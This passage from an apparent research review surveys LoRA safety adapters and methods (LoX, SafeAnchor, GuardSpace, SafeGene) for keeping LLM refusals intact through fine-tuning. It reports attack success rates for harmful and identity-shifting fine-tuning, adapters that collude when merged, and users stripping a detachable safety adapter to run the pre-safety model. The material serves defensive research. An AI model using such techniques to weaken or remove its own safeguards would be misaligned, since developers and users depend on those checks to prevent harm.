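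Other experiments found much smaller effects, and sometimes an improvement. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on five harmless datasets, choosing the LoRA settings that gave the best accuracy on each task, as a developer would. The classifier Llama Guard 3 labelled 5.1% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers harmful before training, 6.9% after training on mathematics, and 3.6% after training on science questions. For Qwen3-4B, mathematics training lowered the share from 27.0% to 8.5%. Safety usually declined in the first one or two passes through the data and then recovered, for reasons the researchers don't know.

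The choice of safety test could reverse the conclusion. After mathematics training, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original model on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another. Training Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice science questions raised its harmfulness rate to 48.7%, but many of its replies to harmful requests were single letters, which the classifier, Llama Guard, often mislabelled as unsafe. A high rate after training on very short answers may therefore mean that the model no longer writes proper answers, rather than that it helps with harmful requests.

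A few unsafe training examples can damage a model's safety more than the fine-tuning task itself. In *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA on mathematics problems. The model's share of harmful answers rose from 4.4% to 8.8% with clean data, and to 56.0% when 10% of the training examples were unsafe.

In all these experiments, the model's refusals were already part of its main weights. A safety adapter might last longer, because a developer can freeze it while training a second adapter for the new task. But the model uses the sum W0 + ΔWsafe + ΔWtask, so the task adapter can cancel the safety adapter's effect without changing its entries. Freezing the safety adapter may therefore not be enough, and in Wei and colleagues' experiment, freezing the weights most important to safety gave refusals little lasting protection. Springer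 and colleagues' argument that training can curve into sensitive directions would also apply to the task adapter.

### Strengthening refusals in advance

LoX tries to make refusals more durable before anyone fine-tunes the model. Like Safe LoRA, it starts from the difference between the aligned and base weights, ΔWalign. Perin and colleagues take the k leading output directions of this difference as the columns of Uk and add an extra copy of the part along them:

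WLoX = Wbase + ΔWalign + αUkUkᵀΔWalign

To choose k, they add only the leading directions of ΔWalign to the base model and find the smallest number that makes it almost as safe as the aligned model. For the Llama 2 model, six directions per matrix were enough. This is further evidence that a low-rank update can produce refusals, since training could have spread this update over many more directions. They set α to 1.25, which makes the part of ΔWalign along these six directions 2.25 times as strong.

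The table gives the attack success rate after each kind of fine-tuning. The "identity shifting" attack trains the model to adopt a persona that always obeys, and "Pure Bad" consists of harmful answers. The last column is for a simpler defence that mixes a few safety examples into the fine-tuning data.

| Fine-tuning data | No defence (%) | LoX (%) | Safety examples mixed in (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
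| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Alpaca | 32 | 9 | 4 |
| Dolly | 52 | 7 | 0 |
| Identity shifting | 84.3 | 42.3 | 14 |
| Pure Bad | 63 | 9 | 57 |

LoX hardly affected how well the model learned the new tasks. Mathematics accuracy was 36.5%, compared with 37.1% without it. However, mixing in safety examples, which made up only 2.5% of the training data, worked at least as well on all three harmless datasets. LoX is most useful when the person doing the fine-tuning can't be relied on to add such examples.

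The method was less reliable on other models. On two versions of Mistral-7B, it lowered attack success after Alpaca training only from 80% to 77% and from 69% to 66%. On a Llama 2 model aligned with about a third as much data, it raised the success rate of the identity-shifting attack from 69.3% to 81.3%. One Mistral model also began to produce nonsense, so the researchers had to reduce α to 0.5.

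Perin and colleagues' explanation is that fine-tuning erodes the safety subspace. They measure the share of the total weight change that lies along the leading alignment directions, and find that this share falls after fine-tuning. But the share can fall even if the safety component stays intact. Suppose the alignment update has length 5 and its component in the safety subspace has length 3, so the share is 0.6. If fine-tuning adds an update of length 5 that is perpendicular to the alignment update and entirely outside the subspace, the total length rises to about 7.07 and the share falls to 0.42, although the safety component still has length 3.

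The LoX paper's map of attack success around the aligned model supports a simpler explanation, that LoX gives refusals a larger margin. Suppose a model refuses as long as one component of its weights is above 1. If alignment sets this component to 1.2 and later training subtracts 0.5, the model stops refusing. LoX would first raise the component to 2.7, so the same training would leave it at 2.2. This works even if safety and the new task use the same directions, so LoX's success isn't evidence that the directions are separate.

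For a safety adapter of rank 6 or less, LoX with k = 6 would multiply the whole adapter by 2.25, because the adapter has no other directions to leave out. A developer could do this by raising the scaling constant in LoRA's formula. The multiplication would probably lead to over-refusal, since it would also strengthen any false refusals the adapter causes.

### Protecting refusals during later training

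SafeAnchor instead constrains each new task adapter. It uses 500 examples of refusals and helpful answers to find the adapter weights to which these answers are most sensitive. About eight directions per layer account for 90% of the sensitivity. It then removes the part of each task gradient that lies along those directions. OGPSA does the same with the roles of safety and ability reversed. SafeAnchor relaxes the constraint in layers that matter less to safety, and updates the protected directions after every domain.

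Two further parts act directly on the model's behaviour. An extra loss term keeps the model's answers to the 500 examples close to those it gave before. A test after each domain triggers a short round of safety training if refusals have dropped by more than 5%.

After training on medical, legal and programming data, Llama-2-7B-Chat had a safety score of 85.2 with SafeAnchor, compared with 43.6 with ordinary LoRA and 48.7 with O-LoRA. SafeAnchor's average score on the three new domains was 61.4, which was 1.3 points lower than ordinary LoRA's. When harmful requests included adversarial suffixes, the model refused 78.4% of them with SafeAnchor and 31.2% with ordinary LoRA. After training on five domains, SafeAnchor's safety score was still 81.6.

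The gradient constraint accounted for most of the improvement. In its strict form, it raised the safety score to 79.6 but lowered performance on the new domains by 4.4 points. If safety and the new tasks used separate directions, removing the safety directions would have barely affected that performance. The relaxed constraint recovered 2.5 of those points and raised the safety score further, to 82.4. Allowing some of the forbidden changes should have made the model less safe, so a protected subspace doesn't fully explain the result.

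GuardSpace, by Zhang and colleagues, applies the activation condition to harmful prompts instead. It requires ΔW_task X ≈ 0, where the columns of X are a layer's input activations on those prompts. It also initialises the task adapter from the parts of the original weights that contribute least to the layer's response to harmful prompts.

When Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained on four tasks with 10% unsafe examples, an average of 43.1% of its answers were harmful with ordinary LoRA and 2.7% with GuardSpace, compared with 4.4% for the original model. Task accuracy was slightly higher with GuardSpace than with LoRA. On clean mathematics data, GuardSpace reduced harmful answers from 8.8% to 2.8%. On Llama-3.1-8B, with unsafe examples mixed into the mathematics data, it reduced them from 74.0% to 12.0%.

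The researchers also removed each part of the method in turn. After mathematics training, 52.0% of Llama 2's answers were harmful when the method kept its special starting point but did not restrict activations. The figure was 5.2% when it restricted activations but used an ordinary starting point, so the restriction provides nearly all the protection.

It also has a cost. The table compares adapters with the same starting point, trained with and without the restriction.

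| Model and task | Harmful (%), unrestricted | Harmful (%), restricted | Accuracy (%), unrestricted | Accuracy (%), restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, mathematics | 52.0 | 3.6 | 28.6 | 28.0 |
| Llama 2, news topics | 58.8 | 2.4 | 91.7 | 85.6 |
| Mistral, mathematics | 61.6 | 12.4 | 50.8 | 49.0 |
| Mistral, news topics | 57.6 | 11.6 | 90.2 | 88.3 |

The models could learn most of each task without the directions that harmful prompts use, but accuracy fell by 0.6 to 6.1 points in every case. This suggests a partial overlap, in between the complete separation Mou and colleagues propose and the strong entanglement Ponkshe and colleagues found.

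Neither study tested a model with a detachable safety adapter, but GuardSpace's condition would apply to one. If the developer records X with the safety adapter attached, then

(W0 + ΔWsafe + ΔWtask)X ≈ (W0 + ΔWsafe)X

so the task adapter leaves the safety adapter's effect on those prompts almost intact. As with SafeAnchor, this works only if whoever trains the task adapter chooses to apply the constraint.

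### Combining safety and task adapters

A developer could also train the task first and add the safety adapter afterwards, so that task training can't weaken it. The adapter would then have to work on a model it has never been attached to. That model must be closely related to the one the adapter was trained on, because the matrices must have the same dimensions and the same directions must play roughly the same role in both. Mou and colleagues didn't move their adapters to other models or combine them with task adapters.

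In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) tested such transfers within five families of models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. For each family, they weakened the refusals of an aligned model and trained an adapter to restore them, with a loss term on harmless data to protect other abilities. They kept the adapter only in the layers that responded most strongly to harmful prompts relative to harmless ones. Then they added it to four models from the same family, each already fine-tuned on a different task. They froze the adapter and used a few safety examples from the new setting to adjust one multiplier per layer.

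Across all the models and tasks, fine-tuning raised attack success by an average of 7.7 percentage points, and adding the adapter then lowered it by an average of 11.5. Task accuracy hardly changed. Attack success fell by 26 points on one version of Qwen2.5-1.5B but by only 3 to 8 points on the four versions of Llama-3-8B. Even with the adapter, the classifier labelled 35% to 48% of the Llama models' answers to one set of harmful prompts as unsafe.

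These figures are probably unreliable as measures of harm. All four tasks train the model to answer with a short label, such as a news topic or "yes" or "no", and Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that this kind of training led to meaningless answers and false alarms. The classifier also labelled 22% to 36% of the original models' answers to AdvBench as unsafe, far more than Marchenko Breneur and colleagues found for other instruction-tuned models by searching for refusal phrases. Some of the improvement that Wang and colleagues report could come from restoring normal written answers. Even so, one adapter helped every fine-tuned model in its family, which is the best direct evidence for the plug-in claim.

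The usual alternative is to teach the task and the refusals together. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) covers seven base models that had no refusal training. Attacks succeeded 69.8% of the time with adapters trained only on a specialist domain, and 1.4% of the time when the same training data also included safety examples. A separate safety adapter would find that hard to match, but joint training produces a single update that a developer can't split into a safety part and a task part.

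The same study also trained a network to convert unsafe domain adapters into safe ones. The network could do this by moving each adapter in its own direction, or by making all the adapters alike, which erased their specialist skills. If the right correction differs between adapters, a single safety patch may not suit them all.

*Colluding LoRA* (2026) found that adapters which look harmless on their own can weaken a model's refusals when they are merged. A developer who combines adapters therefore has to test the merged model for safety, even if each adapter has passed the same tests separately.

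### Leaving the adapter out

Being able to detach a safety adapter is useful to a company that runs the model on its own servers. If a new adapter makes the model refuse too many harmless requests, the company can remove it at once without retraining. This is a weakness for a model that anyone can download, because a user who receives W0 and the adapter as separate files can run W0 alone, which is the model as it was before safety training.

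Publishing only the merged weights, W0 + ΔW, prevents this if W0 stays private, but users then can't switch the patch off or replace it when it causes problems. If W0 is already public, as it is for the open models in these experiments, merging offers no protection because users can download the original. Some safety adapters can't be merged. *CLEAR* changes the strength of its adapter for every prompt, so the adapter has to remain separate while the model runs.

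Removing a safety adapter exactly restores the original weights W0 only if nobody has trained the model further. Suppose someone fine-tunes the merged model, which adds an update D, and then subtracts the adapter. The result is W0 + D, but D was learned while the adapter was in place. If the adapter had made the model refuse useful requests, part of D may counteract those refusals. That part would remain after the adapter is removed and could make the model less safe than W0.
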